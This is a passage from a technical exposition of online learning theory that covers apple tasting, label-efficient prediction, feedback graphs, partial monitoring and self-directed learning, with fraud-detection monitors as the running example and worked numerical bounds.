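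A small change lets the deterministic algorithm tolerate wrong labels. After a false alarm, the monitor halves the weights of the rules that would have flagged the case, instead of eliminating those rules. If a reviewer wrongly clears a fraud, the true rule loses half its weight and regains it only as the monitor misses more violations. At a growth rate of 2% per miss, the weight takes 35 misses to double. With the best growth rate, the total number of mistakes is of order √(T(k + log N)), and Chase and Mehalel prove that no deterministic algorithm for N experts can achieve a better order when N is between T and 2^T. They also show that the monitor doesn't need to know T or k in advance.

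### An adversary that works in phases

The accounts example, with a million payments and a best rule that may contradict up to 1,000 labels, shows why a deterministic monitor can't achieve k + √T. The adversary divides the sequence into 32 phases of 31,250 payments each. All the payments in a phase come from one account, which no other phase uses. The adversary labels every payment the monitor flags "harmless". It can postpone labeling the payments the monitor lets through, because the monitor won't see those labels.

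At the end, the adversary looks at how often the monitor flagged each account.

- If it flagged every account at least 1,000 times, the adversary declares them all honest. The monitor has raised at least 32,000 false alarms. The rule that flags some 33rd account, which never appeared, fits every label.
- If it flagged some account fewer than 1,000 times, the adversary declares that account fraudulent and gives the label "violation" to all of its payments that the monitor let through. The monitor's prediction disagrees with the label on every one of the 31,250 payments in that phase. The rule that flags this account contradicts fewer than 1,000 labels, namely those on the flagged payments.

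Either way, the monitor makes at least 31,250 mistakes. In general, there are about √(T/k) phases of about √(kT) cases each, and the monitor makes about √(kT) mistakes.

If we treat the contradicted labels as reviewer errors, the monitor's flags in the second case were correct, but it still missed more than 30,250 frauds. The adversary needed fewer than 1,000 false clearances to cause these misses, because it could place every one on a payment the monitor was going to inspect. Each false clearance gains the fraudster roughly 30 further payments.

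The adversary can use this strategy in any class with effective width 2 or more, not just with the accounts. It takes a long enough line of cases and uses one in each phase. If the monitor flags a case too rarely, the rule at that case's exit becomes the best rule. Chase and Mehalel use the same idea to prove the lower bound for every class in the middle row.

When a monitor inspects at random, each error leads to roughly one extra miss rather than 30, because the adversary has to place the errors without knowing which payments the monitor will inspect. If the adversary spreads 1,000 errors evenly over 31,250 fraudulent payments, about 97% of the inspected payments still get the right label. If it puts all the errors on the first 1,000 payments, it hides the fraud for that long, but every later inspection gives the right label.

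Random inspection still has the better worst-case guarantee when we include the constants. The phase adversary needs only 33 accounts, so it works equally well if the monitor considers 1,000. With 1,000 accounts, EXP4.AT makes at most 1,000 + 7,900 = 8,900 mistakes in expectation, while every deterministic monitor makes at least 31,250 on some sequence.

It does not survive a reviewer whose errors follow the inspections. Suppose a corrupt reviewer clears the first 1,000 payments from account a that the monitor flags, whichever payments those are. A monitor that inspects at a rate of p lets through about 1/p payments for each one it inspects, so it misses about 1,000/p frauds before it gets a true label. To balance these misses against needless inspections over a million payments, it has to inspect about 3% of them, and both ceilings are then about 32,000. Randomness no longer helps, because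 the errors land on inspected payments without anyone having to predict the draws. (In the theory's terms, k is much larger than 1,000 here, since the reviewer would also have cleared the payments that the monitor let through.)

### What certainty is worth

Chase and Mehalel give several reasons for preferring deterministic learners, one of which is that their guarantees hold with certainty and not just on average. In the accounts example, random inspection at 1% has a 5% chance of missing the first 298 payments from account a, whereas the counting monitor never misses more than 100. If we want random inspection to catch a within a fixed number of its payments with 99.9% probability, the best compromise is to inspect about 2.6% of payments. This catches a within about 263 of its payments and causes up to about 263 needless inspections on average. Together these come to about 526, more than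 twice the counting monitor's total of 201, and there is still a 0.1% chance of failure.

They also argue that deterministic guarantees hold against adaptive adversaries as well as oblivious ones. A random learner's guarantee against oblivious adversaries may not hold against adaptive ones. For bandit feedback, *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) defines separate optimal bounds for the two adversaries because the bounds might differ. The argument has less force for random inspection with a perfect rule, because the bound of M+ + 2√(T·M−) holds against an adversary that adapts to earlier rounds but can't predict the next draw.

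That condition can fail in practice. If a fraudster obtains the seed of the random number generator, they can work out when the monitor will inspect and send all the fraudulent payments in other rounds. The counting monitor's bound holds even if the adversary knows exactly when it will inspect.

But a fraudster who knows the count can also stop before an inspection. Someone who makes 100 payments and then abandons the account runs no risk under the counting rule, while random inspection at 1% has a 63% chance of catching at least one of those payments. The mistake bound does not reflect this difference, because it takes the sequence of cases as given and excludes any fraud that the risk of inspection might have deterred.

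There is therefore a good case for predictable inspection when labels are clean and rules can be tested one at a time. The case is much weaker when labels are unreliable, because a certain guarantee is of little use if it allows several times as many mistakes as a random monitor makes on average. A monitor can also combine the two methods. For the 10,000 payments, it could inspect 1% at random and also inspect any account it has not yet inspected once 300 of that account's payments have gone through. The extra rule adds at most 33 false alarms, which raises the upper bound on expected mistakes from 199 to 232. If the labels are correct, it also guarantees that no more than 300 fraudulent payments get through.

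## When every inspection has a price: label-efficient prediction

In apple tasting, a monitor inspects every case it predicts is a violation, and an inspection that confirms a violation carries no penalty. A card company, by contrast, can block a payment without investigating it or investigate one it lets through, and it pays the investigator whatever the result. Label-efficient prediction models this situation by having the learner make a prediction and then separately decide whether to pay for the label.

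Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, introduced the model. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary chooses a case and its true label.
2. The learner sees the case and the predictions of N experts, which can simply be the rules in a class.
3. The learner predicts 0 or 1.
4. The learner decides whether to buy the label, and sees it only if it does.

Helmbold and Panizza assume that one expert is always right. They count labels and mistakes separately and ask how many mistakes a learner must accept if it buys only a certain number of labels. In their definition, a wrong prediction is a mistake only if the learner didn't buy the label. Their reason is that a learner that has asked for a label can often wait for it before acting, as a company does when it holds a payment until the investigator reports. If a monitor makes 40 wrong predictions and buys the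 labels for 15 of them, it has made 25 mistakes. (Helmbold and Panizza use the term "total error" for all 40.)

| Decision | Cost if harmless | Cost if a violation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple tasting: flag | 1 mistake | nothing | yes |
| Apple tasting: let through | nothing | 1 mistake | no |
| Label-efficient: buy the label | 1 label | 1 label | yes |
| Label-efficient: predict "violation", don't buy | 1 mistake | nothing | no |
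| Label-efficient: predict "harmless", don't buy | nothing | 1 mistake | no |

### How many mistakes a label prevents

A learner can avoid all mistakes by requesting the label whenever the surviving experts disagree. Each of these labels eliminates at least one of the N experts, so the learner requests at most N − 1 labels, however long the sequence is. If it can request far fewer, the number of mistakes grows with the sequence length T.

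Suppose the learner requests at most L labels on average (L is a limit here, not the Littlestone dimension), follows the majority of the surviving experts, and has at least 3L experts. The adversary can then use 3L accounts, each making T/(3L) payments in a row, and pick one at random to be fraudulent. Each account has its own expert, which predicts that this account is fraudulent and all the others are honest.

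The majority predicts "harmless" for every payment. On average, the learner buys labels for at most L of the 3L accounts, so the probability that it buys one for the fraudulent account is at most 1/3. If it doesn't, it misses all of that account's payments. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least

$$\frac23\cdot\frac{T}{3L}=\frac{2T}{9L}.$$

Following the majority doesn't cause these mistakes. Helmbold and Panizza show that a learner that follows the majority can still be optimal, as long as it tosses a coin when the experts are evenly split or when it has run out of labels.

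For an upper bound, let the learner buy each label with probability p = L/T whenever the surviving experts disagree. If the majority is wrong and the learner buys the label, at least half of the experts drop out, which can happen at most log₂N times. Between two such purchases, the learner makes 1/p − 1 mistakes on average, as in the proof for random inspection. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}]\;\le\;\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)\log_2N=\frac{(T-L)\log_2N}{L}.$$

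With T = 1,000,000 cases, L = 1,000 labels and N = 3,000 experts, the adversary can force at least 222 mistakes, and a learner that requests labels at random makes at most about 11,500.

Much of the gap comes from the factor log₂N, which is 11.6 here. This factor is unnecessary in the accounts example, because one bought label on the fraudulent account eliminates every expert but one. A learner that buys labels at random therefore needs only one such label, and it makes at most 999 mistakes.

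Helmbold and Panizza use this to save labels. Suppose the minority makes up a share r of the surviving experts. If the minority turns out to be right, a bought label leaves only that share, so the learner can afford to buy less often when r is small. To limit the expected number of mistakes to M, it buys with probability

$$p(r)=\frac{\log_2N}{\log_2N+M\log_2(1/r)}.$$

For M = 999 and 3,000 experts, this rate is about 1.1% when the experts are evenly split and 0.1% when one disagrees with all the others. On a million payments from the accounts example, the learner requests about 1,000 labels. It would need a fixed rate of 1.1% to guarantee the same limit for every set of experts, and it could then request about 11,400.

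We can also combine the two counts by treating each label as equivalent to c mistakes. The upper bound on the total is then roughly T·log₂N/L + cL, which reaches its minimum of 2√(cT·log₂N) at L = √(T·log₂N/c). For a million cases, 3,000 experts and c = 1, the learner would request about 3,400 labels and the total would be at most about 6,800. So when some rule is perfect, the bound still grows like √T even if we count every label the learner requests.

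### A strict budget

If the learner can never exceed its label budget, a single label can make an enormous difference. Suppose there are three experts, a million cases and a budget of one label. On every case, two experts predict "harmless" and one predicts "violation".

If the learner requests the label and the majority is right, two experts remain. The adversary then makes them disagree on every case, and without labels the learner can only guess. If the learner doesn't request the label, the dissenting expert may be right, in which case the learner makes a mistake. Helmbold and Panizza give a recursive formula for the best strategy in such games. Here, the learner should request the label with probability 2/(t + 1) when t cases remain, and the expected number of mistakes is (T − 1)/3, or 333,333. With a second label, it would make no mistakes, because two labels are enough to identify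 the right expert among three.

Helmbold and Panizza argue that a learner must choose at random which labels to buy, because an adversary who can predict the choices will make the majority wrong exactly when the learner doesn't buy. This is a problem for a learner that looks only at which experts survive, but one that also remembers what it let through can use the counting method for deterministic monitors. If it buys the label for the 1,001st payment from each account, it buys at most 999 labels and misses at most 1,000 frauds in a million payments.

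### Buying labels when no expert is perfect

Without a perfect expert, the learner does have to buy labels at random. If the adversary knows which labels the learner will buy, it can set each of those by a coin toss. It then picks 0 or 1 at random and gives that label to all the other cases. The bought labels contain no information about this choice, so on average the learner gets half of the other cases wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" gets all of them right.

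Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, determined the best possible regret for a given number of labels m. Their learner uses exponential weights, as EXP4.AT does, but requests the label with probability m/T in every round, regardless of the case or its own prediction. When it requests a label, it gives each expert that was wrong an estimated loss of T/m.

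Every wrong prediction now counts as a mistake, even if the learner bought the label. With learning rate η, the proof gives

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T^2}{2m},$$

and the best choice of η makes this T√(2 ln N/m). The second term is larger than with full information because each estimated loss is either 0 or T/m, which makes the estimates noisy.

No learner can do much better, even with only two experts, "always 0" and "always 1". Suppose each label is 1 with a probability that is either 1/(4√m) above or 1/(4√m) below one half. With m = 10,000 requested labels, that probability is 50.25% or 49.75%. The more likely label then leads by 50 on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 100. The learner therefore has at least a 28% chance of predicting the less likely label, which leads to an average of one extra mistake per 200 cases. In general, the learner's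 regret is at least 0.14·T/√m.

For a million cases, the bounds are:

| Labels bought | Upper bound, 1,000 experts | Lower bound, two experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 117,500 | 4,400 |
| 10,000 | 37,200 | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 11,800 | 440 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,700 | 140 |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels reduces the regret by a factor of ten, or the number of mistakes by a factor of about a hundred if one expert is perfect. If the best expert makes k mistakes, a more careful analysis gives a regret of order √(kT·ln(NT)/m) + T·ln(NT)/m. When k = 0, only the second term remains, and it is inversely proportional to m. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) gives another improvement for easy sequences, with a bound that depends on how much the best action's losses vary over time, which can be far less than T.

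The upper bound on the regret per case is √(2 ln N/m), which doesn't contain T. To bring it down to 1% with 1,000 experts, the learner needs about 138,000 labels, whether there are a million cases or a billion.

*Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), the conference version, shows that average regret can shrink to zero as the number of cases T grows, with only about (ln T)(ln ln T)² labels, slightly more than logarithmic. The learner uses the doubling trick and needs a slowly growing number of labels in each phase, but the total stays small because there are only about log₂T phases. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 95 labels for a million cases and 190 for a billion. However, this result describes the limit, and the guarantee would be almost useless for a million cases. With 95 labels and 1,000 experts, the regret bound is about 380,000.

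### Buying when the experts disagree

The learner above requests labels at the same rate whether or not the experts agree. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, looked for the lowest probability of requesting a label that still gives the same regret bound as seeing every label.

They first assume that one of the N experts is never wrong. The halving algorithm, which sees every label, then makes at most log₂N wrong predictions. A learner that skips some labels can keep this bound if each wrong prediction still leads, on average, to the equivalent of one halving of the remaining experts. Suppose one expert in 1,024 disagrees with the rest. If that expert is right, seeing the label eliminates the other 1,023, which is equivalent to ten halvings, so the learner needs to request only one such label in ten. In general, when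 a share r of the experts is in the minority, the learner requests the label with probability 1/log₂(1/r). This probability is 1 when the experts are evenly split and 1/3 when the minority is one in eight.

Without a perfect expert, the learner uses exponential weights again. Let A be the weighted share of experts that predict 1. The buying probability is

$$q=\min\{4A(1-A)+\eta/3,\;1\}.$$

The learner always buys the label when the split is even, about 36% of the time when it is 90:10, and about 4% of the time when it is 99:1. With a million cases and 1,000 experts, the term η/3 keeps the probability of buying at 0.25% or more. The regret bound is about 1,860, the same as with full information.

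Under apple-tasting feedback, when nearly all the weight is on "violation", a monitor has to flag the case and trigger an inspection, even though it will probably learn very little from the label. A learner that requests labels separately can predict "violation" without requesting the label.

How much adaptive buying saves depends on the sequence. In the worst case, a learner that buys m labels has regret of at least 0.14·T/√m, so keeping regret to order √T takes a number of labels proportional to T. Castro and colleagues prove that the learner buys fewer labels when one expert is clearly best. If that expert's expected loss is at least Δ below every other expert's in every round, the learner buys about √T/Δ² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

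The constants are large, though. With 1,000 experts and Δ = 0.1, their explicit bound exceeds the number of cases until T is more than 130 million. The evidence for savings on shorter sequences comes from their simulations, which used 50,000 cases, 225 threshold rules and noisy labels. Even the best threshold was wrong on 37.5% of cases in one setting and about 26% in the other. In both, adaptive buying had slightly higher regret than a learner that saw every label, but it bought far fewer labels, especially in the less noisy setting.

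### Asking before acting

So far, a wrong prediction has counted against the noisy-label learner even when it requested the label. But a platform that sends a doubtful post to a human reviewer can wait for the answer before acting. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) uses content moderation as its example and studies a learner that, on up to k occasions, may ask which action is best before it acts.

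They find these rates, leaving out constants and the number of actions:

| Feedback | Regret without advance answers | Regret with k advance answers |
|---|---|---|
| On every case | √T | the smaller of √T and T/k |
| Only on the k queried cases | T/√k | the smaller of T/√k and T²/k² |

With a million cases and feedback on all of them, 10,000 queries reduce the regret from order 1,000 to order 100. That is a large reduction given that the queries cover only 1% of the cases and the learner would have got most of those right anyway. If only the queries give feedback, advance answers start to help at T^(2/3) queries, or 10,000 here. With 100,000 queries, they reduce the regret from order 3,200 to order 100.

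To see where the gain comes from, take the version with feedback on every case. Let X be the number of mistakes that the best fixed action makes. Apart from factors close to 1, the regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\eta X-\frac kT X,$$

where N is the number of actions. The last term is there because the learner makes no mistake on the queried cases, while the best fixed action gets about (k/T)·X of them wrong. If we set η = k/T, the two terms with X cancel, leaving T·ln N/k. The queries therefore let the learner use a higher learning rate than it otherwise could, and it finds the best action sooner.

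The regret excludes the price of the queries. If each query costs c and queries provide the only feedback, the total is of order T²/k² + ck. This is smallest when k is of order T^(2/3), which makes the total of order T^(2/3) too. So the advance answers are valuable to a platform that already has its reviewers, but they don't improve the growth rate of this guarantee if every review has a fixed price.

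### From √T to T^(2/3)

The same exponent appears when the learner predicts first and pays for each label afterwards. Leaving out the constant √2 in the regret bound, the total cost of buying m labels at a price of c mistakes each is

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{m}}+cm.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

$$m=\left(\frac{T^2\ln N}{4c^2}\right)^{1/3},\qquad \text{total}=3cm=3\left(\frac{c\,T^2\ln N}{4}\right)^{1/3}.$$

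The total therefore grows like T^(2/3). With a million cases, 1,000 experts and c = 1, the learner buys about 12,000 labels and the total is about 36,000, or 45,000 with the constant restored. For the same numbers under apple-tasting feedback, EXP4.AT's regret is at most 7,900. Making the sequence a thousand times longer multiplies the total with priced labels by 100, but the bound for EXP4.AT by only about 32.

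A cleverer learner can't avoid the exponent 2/3 in the worst case, since the lower bound on the regret also falls only as 1/√m. A perfect rule does avoid it, because the number of mistakes then falls as 1/m:

| | Some rule is perfect | No rule is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple-tasting feedback | up to order √T | order √T |
| Fixed price for every label | up to order √T | order T^(2/3) |

(The table leaves out logarithms and assumes a finite class of rules.)

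The difference comes from how much loss the monitor incurs to gather labels when the choice is close. Suppose a monitor only has to choose between flagging everything and letting everything through, and the better option makes Δ fewer mistakes per case. The monitor needs about 1/Δ² labels to find out which option is better.

Under apple-tasting feedback, the monitor gets a label only when it flags a case. Even when flagging is the worse option, it adds only Δ expected mistakes per case compared with letting the case through. Finding out which option is better takes about 1/Δ² labels, so it adds at most about 1/Δ mistakes. A monitor that never finds out could make ΔT extra mistakes over T cases. The adversary's best choice is Δ = 1/√T, which makes both amounts √T.

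Telling apart two options whose mistake rates differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² labels. If each label adds c to the monitor's loss, however close the options are, the labels add c/Δ² in total. This equals ΔT, the loss from using the worse option for all T cases, when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3). With a million cases and Δ = 1%, the monitor needs about 10,000 labels. Collecting them leads to about 100 extra mistakes under apple-tasting feedback. If each label instead counts as one mistake, they add 10,000, as much as using the worse option for the whole sequence.

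If one expert is better by a wide margin, the adaptive learner of Castro and colleagues needs only about √T labels, so its total cost is of order √T even if it pays for each label. The exponent 2/3 comes from sequences where the margin is just too small to be worth the labels.

### Feedback graphs

Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, give a general test for which rate applies. They draw each action as a point, with an arrow from action i to action j if choosing i reveals the loss of j. An action has an arrow to itself if choosing it reveals its own loss.

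An action is observable if at least one arrow points to it. It is *strongly* observable if it has an arrow from itself or an arrow from every other action. Leaving out logarithms and numbers that depend on the graph, the regret grows as follows:

- It is of order √T if every action is strongly observable.
- It is of order T^(2/3) if every action is observable but at least one isn't strongly observable.
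- It is of order T if some action isn't observable.

In the graph for apple tasting, flagging has an arrow to itself and an arrow to letting a case through, because flagging reveals the true label, which determines the loss of both actions. Letting a case through has no outgoing arrows. Both actions are strongly observable, flagging because it has an arrow to itself and letting through because it has an arrow from the only other action. So the regret is of order √T.

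A learner doesn't need to see the loss of the action it chose if every other action would have revealed it. In another example from the paper, a police officer chooses one of K places to stand each day and later hears about every crime committed. The officer never learns whether standing there prevented a crime, but would have found out by standing anywhere else. The regret is of order √(T ln K), the same as with full information.

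When labels have a price, the learner has three actions: buying the label, predicting "violation" and predicting "harmless". Alon and colleagues give buying a fixed loss of 1. Buying has arrows to both predictions, and the predictions have no outgoing arrows. Each prediction is observable because it has an arrow from buying, but it is not strongly observable because it has none from itself or from the other prediction. The regret is therefore of order T^(2/3).

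*Learning on the Edge* (2022) points out that this rate can't occur with only two actions. An arrow pointing to either action comes from that action itself or from the only other action, so the action is strongly observable.

The difference also affects how often the learner should explore. Exp3.G, the algorithm in Alon and colleagues' paper, combines exponential weights with a share of random exploration. For a million cases, this share is 0.1% in apple tasting and about 1% with priced labels.

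### When a price does not change the rate

A feedback graph shows which losses each action reveals, but doesn't restrict their values. In partial monitoring, we also know the table of losses, which can make a problem easier. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013) classify such games in *Partial monitoring* by how fast regret must grow, and the same rates of √T, T^(2/3) and T appear.

To apply the classification to a monitor, suppose a case is a violation with probability v. The regret then depends, roughly, on how the monitor can compare pairs of actions that tie for best at some value of v. If it can compare every such pair by using only the two actions in it, the regret is of order √T. If it needs a third, worse action to compare any such pair, the regret is of order T^(2/3).

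In apple tasting, flagging and letting through tie at v = 50%, and flagging reveals the label. This remains true if the company also pays for inspections that find a violation. Suppose such an inspection costs 0.2 mistakes. The tie moves to about 56%, but flagging is still one of the two tied actions and still reveals the label, so the regret is again of order √T. (The comparison is with the better of the two options, and "flag everything" also has to pay for its inspections.)

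Now the monitor can either predict without inspecting, or inspect at a loss of c and then act correctly, as Helmbold and Panizza assume. If c is above one half, inspecting is never the best action. The two predictions tie at v = 50% and neither reveals the label, so the regret is of order T^(2/3). If c is below one half, inspecting is best whenever v is between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, for example, "harmless" is best up to 20%, inspecting from 20% to 80%, and "violation" above that. Each prediction then ties for best only with inspecting, which reveals the label, so the regret is of order √T again.

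This exception applies only if the label arrives in time to prevent the mistake. If the company investigates only after it has blocked the payment or let it through, it pays c for the label on top of the cost of any mistake, so buying a label is never the best action if c is positive. A company that investigates every payment it blocks, and no others, can therefore expect regret of order √T even if it pays for each investigation. If it blocks payments without investigating them and pays for separate investigations afterwards, its worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3).

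## When the monitor can choose the order of cases

In every model so far, the cases arrive in an order that the monitor can't change. A reviewer of stored logs has more freedom, because the whole batch is available from the start and the reviewer can decide which case to look at next. Devale and colleagues study this situation under the name self-directed apple tasting:

1. The adversary hands over a batch of n cases without labels. The same case may appear several times.
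2. The monitor picks any remaining case and predicts 0 or 1.
3. As before, the true label appears only after a prediction of 1.
4. The monitor repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has judged the whole batch.

The adversary may choose each label after seeing which case the monitor picked, as long as some rule in H fits all the labels. One practical example is a company that has all the applications for a job and decides one by one whom to interview.

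### From the highest score down

In the earlier example with a continuous risk score, a payment is fraudulent if its score is at or above an unknown threshold. An adversary that controls the order of the payments can force at least 5,000 mistakes on average over 10,000 payments.

A monitor that chooses the order can flag payments from the highest score down. Once it finds a harmless payment, all the payments below it must be harmless too, so the monitor lets them through. The monitor raises at most one false alarm and misses no fraud. If the batch contains 200 frauds, it inspects at most 201 payments.

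With full information, the monitor could just as well start at the bottom and predict "harmless" until the first fraud appeared, making only one mistake. Under apple-tasting feedback, it would get no labels that way. If it flagged payments from the bottom up, every harmless payment would be a false alarm.

Part of the improvement comes from knowing the batch, even without control over the order. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, study a learner that sees all the cases in advance but has to take them in the adversary's order. With full information, its mistakes grow like n, like log n or not at all. For thresholds they grow like log n, whereas a learner that picks the order makes one mistake, as *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) recalls. For 10,000 payments, the bounds are:

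| | Full information | Apple tasting |
|---|---|---|
| Scores unknown in advance, adversary's order | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Scores known in advance, adversary's order | at most 13 | between 50 and 340 |
| Scores known in advance, monitor's order | 1 | 1 |

The range from 50 to 340 follows from the effective-width bounds, because only 10,001 different threshold rules matter for a known batch. The lower end is the same as for the risk score with 1,023 levels, because the adversary can use the same sequence.

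### Three measures of a class

Which classes become easier in this way depends on three measures.

The VC dimension is the largest number of cases to which the rules in H can give every possible combination of labels. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold flags the lower of two scores without also flagging the higher. If fraud falls in a band between two unknown limits, it is 2, because whatever labels two scores have, some band fits them, but no band contains the outer two of three scores without the middle one. Thresholds on a continuous scale have an infinite Littlestone dimension because the adversary can choose each new score in response to the earlier labels, which it can't do in a fixed batch.

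The star number comes from Hanneke and Yang's *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), which studies learners that choose which cases to have labelled. Devale and colleagues use the version centred on the all-harmless rule, which is the size of the largest set of cases that could all be harmless and in which each case could also be the only violation in the set. For thresholds it is 1, since fraud at one score implies fraud at every higher score. It is infinite for the class with one fraudulent account, because any set of accounts, however large, meets this condition.

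A star set resembles the line of cases in an apple tree of width 1, but its condition is stricter. Each case in a line only has to be a possible *first* violation, so later cases may be violations as well. For the risk score with 1,023 levels, the longest line contains all 1,023 scores, but the star number is 1. The adversary needs the scores in increasing order, and a monitor that controls the order can start with the highest score instead. A star set is a valid line in any order, so rearranging it doesn't help the monitor.

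*The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (Devulapalli and Hanneke, 2024) defines the third measure, the self-directed dimension. This is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes on the worst batch when the learner chooses the order and sees every label. For the band of scores, the dimension is 2. The learner goes from the lowest score upwards, predicting "harmless" until it sees the first fraud, then "violation" until it sees a harmless case, and "harmless" from there on. If fraud requires each of d numerical features to fall within its own limits, the dimension is 2d.

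### Four possible rates

In the realizable setting, these measures determine how the best possible number of mistakes grows with the size of the batch:

| VC dimension | Star number | Self-directed dimension | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | infinite | infinite | order n |
| finite | infinite | finite or infinite | order √n, up to a logarithmic factor |
| finite | finite | infinite | grows without limit, but at most like log n |
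| finite | finite | finite | constant |

When the adversary controls the order, there are only three rates, and a class can have a much worse one:

| Class | VC dimension | Star number | Self-directed dimension | Monitor's order | Adversary's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a continuous score | 1 | 1 | 1 | constant | order n |
| One fraudulent account | 1 | infinite | 1 | order √n | order √n |
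| One honest account | 1 | 1 | 1 | constant | constant |
| Band of scores, any width | 2 | infinite | 2 | about √n | order n |
| Band at least 0.1 wide | 2 | 20 to 22 | 2 | constant | order n |

The last two rows differ because a very narrow band could contain any one score in the batch and no others. A minimum width of 0.1 prevents this when the scores are close together. Hanneke and Yang calculate the star number for such bands, using the all-harmless rule as the centre of their construction.

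If the VC dimension is infinite, the monitor cannot learn in any order it chooses. The adversary gives the monitor n cases for which every combination of labels is possible and tosses a coin for each label. The monitor then makes n/2 mistakes on average.

### Looking for one fraudulent account

For the class with one fraudulent account, the adversary can use a batch of 10,000 payments, 100 from each of 100 accounts. It declares all the accounts honest with probability 101/301, or about 34%. Otherwise, it picks one account at random to be fraudulent.

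One inspection settles an account, so a sensible monitor tests accounts one at a time and stops when it finds the fraudulent one or gives up. It has to decide how many honest accounts to test before giving up:

- If it tests none, it misses 100 frauds with probability 200/301, or about 66 on average.
- If it is prepared to test all 100, it misses nothing but raises about 66 false alarms on average.
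- If it gives up after 50, it makes about 75 mistakes on average.

No choice gives fewer than 66 mistakes, and the order of the tests makes no difference because nothing distinguishes the accounts in advance. In general, a batch with d accounts and d payments from each forces at least 2d²/(3d + 1) mistakes, or roughly ⅔√n. The same bound holds for any star set of d cases, each repeated d times, so an infinite star number always leads to at least order √n mistakes.

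Knowing the batch helps the monitor avoid some mistakes. It can count the payments from each account, test the k largest accounts and, if they are all honest, let the rest through. This produces at most k false alarms, plus as many misses as the next-largest account has payments. For 10,000 payments, some k keeps the total at 140 or below, because otherwise the accounts would need at least 141 + 140 + … + 1 = 10,011 payments between them. The limit for the live monitor that counts payments was 201. But the monitor doesn't need to choose the order to get the lower limit, since it could inspect the first payment from each of the k accounts whenever it arrived.

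For other classes with a finite VC dimension V, Devale and colleagues give a deterministic monitor that makes at most 2√(V·n·ln n) + 1 mistakes. If the adversary must fix all the labels in advance, a simpler method removes the logarithm from the bound. The monitor flags a random sample of about √(V·n) cases and uses their labels to predict the rest. A known prediction method errs on each remaining case with probability at most V divided by the sample size, so the expected total is at most 2√(V·n) + 1. With V = 1 and 10,000 cases, the monitor flags 100 at random and gets at most about 1% of the others wrong on average. A live monitor can't rely on its first 100 cases this way, because later ones may be quite different.

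### When the star number is finite

If the star number s is finite, the number of mistakes grows at most like log n. The proof has the monitor add combined rules to H, each of which flags every case that at least one of its component rules flags. If each of s cases can be the only violation, these combinations produce every possible set of labels for those cases. The enlarged class still has star number s, and its VC dimension is therefore also s. (Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, proves the mirror-image result, for combinations that flag only what all their components flag.) By Sauer's lemma, a standard result, the enlarged class can label the batch in at most about nˢ ways.

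The monitor then uses a theorem about finite families of sets in which the union of any two sets is also in the family. In any such family, some element belongs to a substantial share of the sets. Peter Frankl conjectured in 1979 that this share is at least one half. *Entropy methods in combinatorics* (2026) presents Justin Gilmer's proof that it is at least 1%, and proofs after Gilmer's raised the figure to about 38%.

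This means the monitor can always find a case that at least 38% of the surviving rules would flag. It flags the case that the most surviving rules would flag, so each false alarm eliminates at least 38% of them. It stops only when no surviving rule would flag any remaining case, so it never misses a violation. It raises at most s·ln n/0.38 false alarms, or about 72 for s = 2 and n = 1,000,000 cases.

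If the self-directed dimension D is also finite, the monitor can do better on large batches. It simulates a full-information learner and looks for that learner's first wrong prediction. The monitor can check a prediction of "violation" by flagging the case, but checking the predictions of "harmless" may cause false alarms. Those false alarms form a star set, so each search produces at most s of them. The learner makes at most D wrong predictions, so the monitor makes at most s·D mistakes. For bands at least 0.1 wide, the monitor makes at most 22 × 2 = 44 mistakes, however large the batch.

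Devale and colleagues at first expected only three rates and spent a long time trying to prove a constant bound for every class with a finite star number. They then learned from OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Pro of a 1999 construction that led to a counterexample. Their class has star number 2, and its batches have 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 cases. In each batch after the first, whichever case the monitor picks and whichever label it gets, a copy of the previous problem remains, so the adversary can toss a coin for the label and add half a mistake on average each time. The number of mistakes has no upper limit, but this adversary needs more than three million cases to force two mistakes.

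### Noisy labels

Most of the benefit of choosing the order disappears if no rule is perfect. If a reviewer wrongly clears the payment with the highest score, the monitor that works from the top down lets the whole batch through.

In the agnostic setting, the best possible regret is between order √(V·n) and order √(V·n·ln n) if the VC dimension V is finite, and of order n if it is infinite. The upper bound comes from running EXP4.AT with one expert for each way that the rules in H can label the batch. For thresholds and a million payments, there are at most 1,000,001 experts, and the regret is at most about 11,200. The algorithm can take the payments in any order, so its advantage over a live monitor comes entirely from knowing the batch. Devulapalli and Hanneke show that for some batches, even a learner that chooses the order and sees every label has regret of at least order √(V·n).

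### Cases that can wait

A live monitor usually has to decide whether to let a payment through before it sees the next one. In the self-directed model, the monitor can leave any case until later without penalty, so a violation it catches last counts the same as one it catches first. That may be reasonable for a review of old records, but not for a monitor that is supposed to prevent harm.

Some systems can hold cases for a limited time. If a company receives 10,000 payments over 100 days and holds each day's payments until the evening, it can work through each batch from the highest score down. For a threshold rule, this guarantees no missed frauds and at most one false alarm per batch, or 100 in total. If the company held payments for only an hour at a time, there would be 2,400 batches and up to 2,400 false alarms.

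## What the data hide when unflagged cases are never audited

The bounds so far limit how many violations a monitor can miss in the worst case. A company that runs a monitor also wants to know how many violations the monitor has actually missed, but it can't learn this from the monitor's records if nobody ever inspects an unflagged case.

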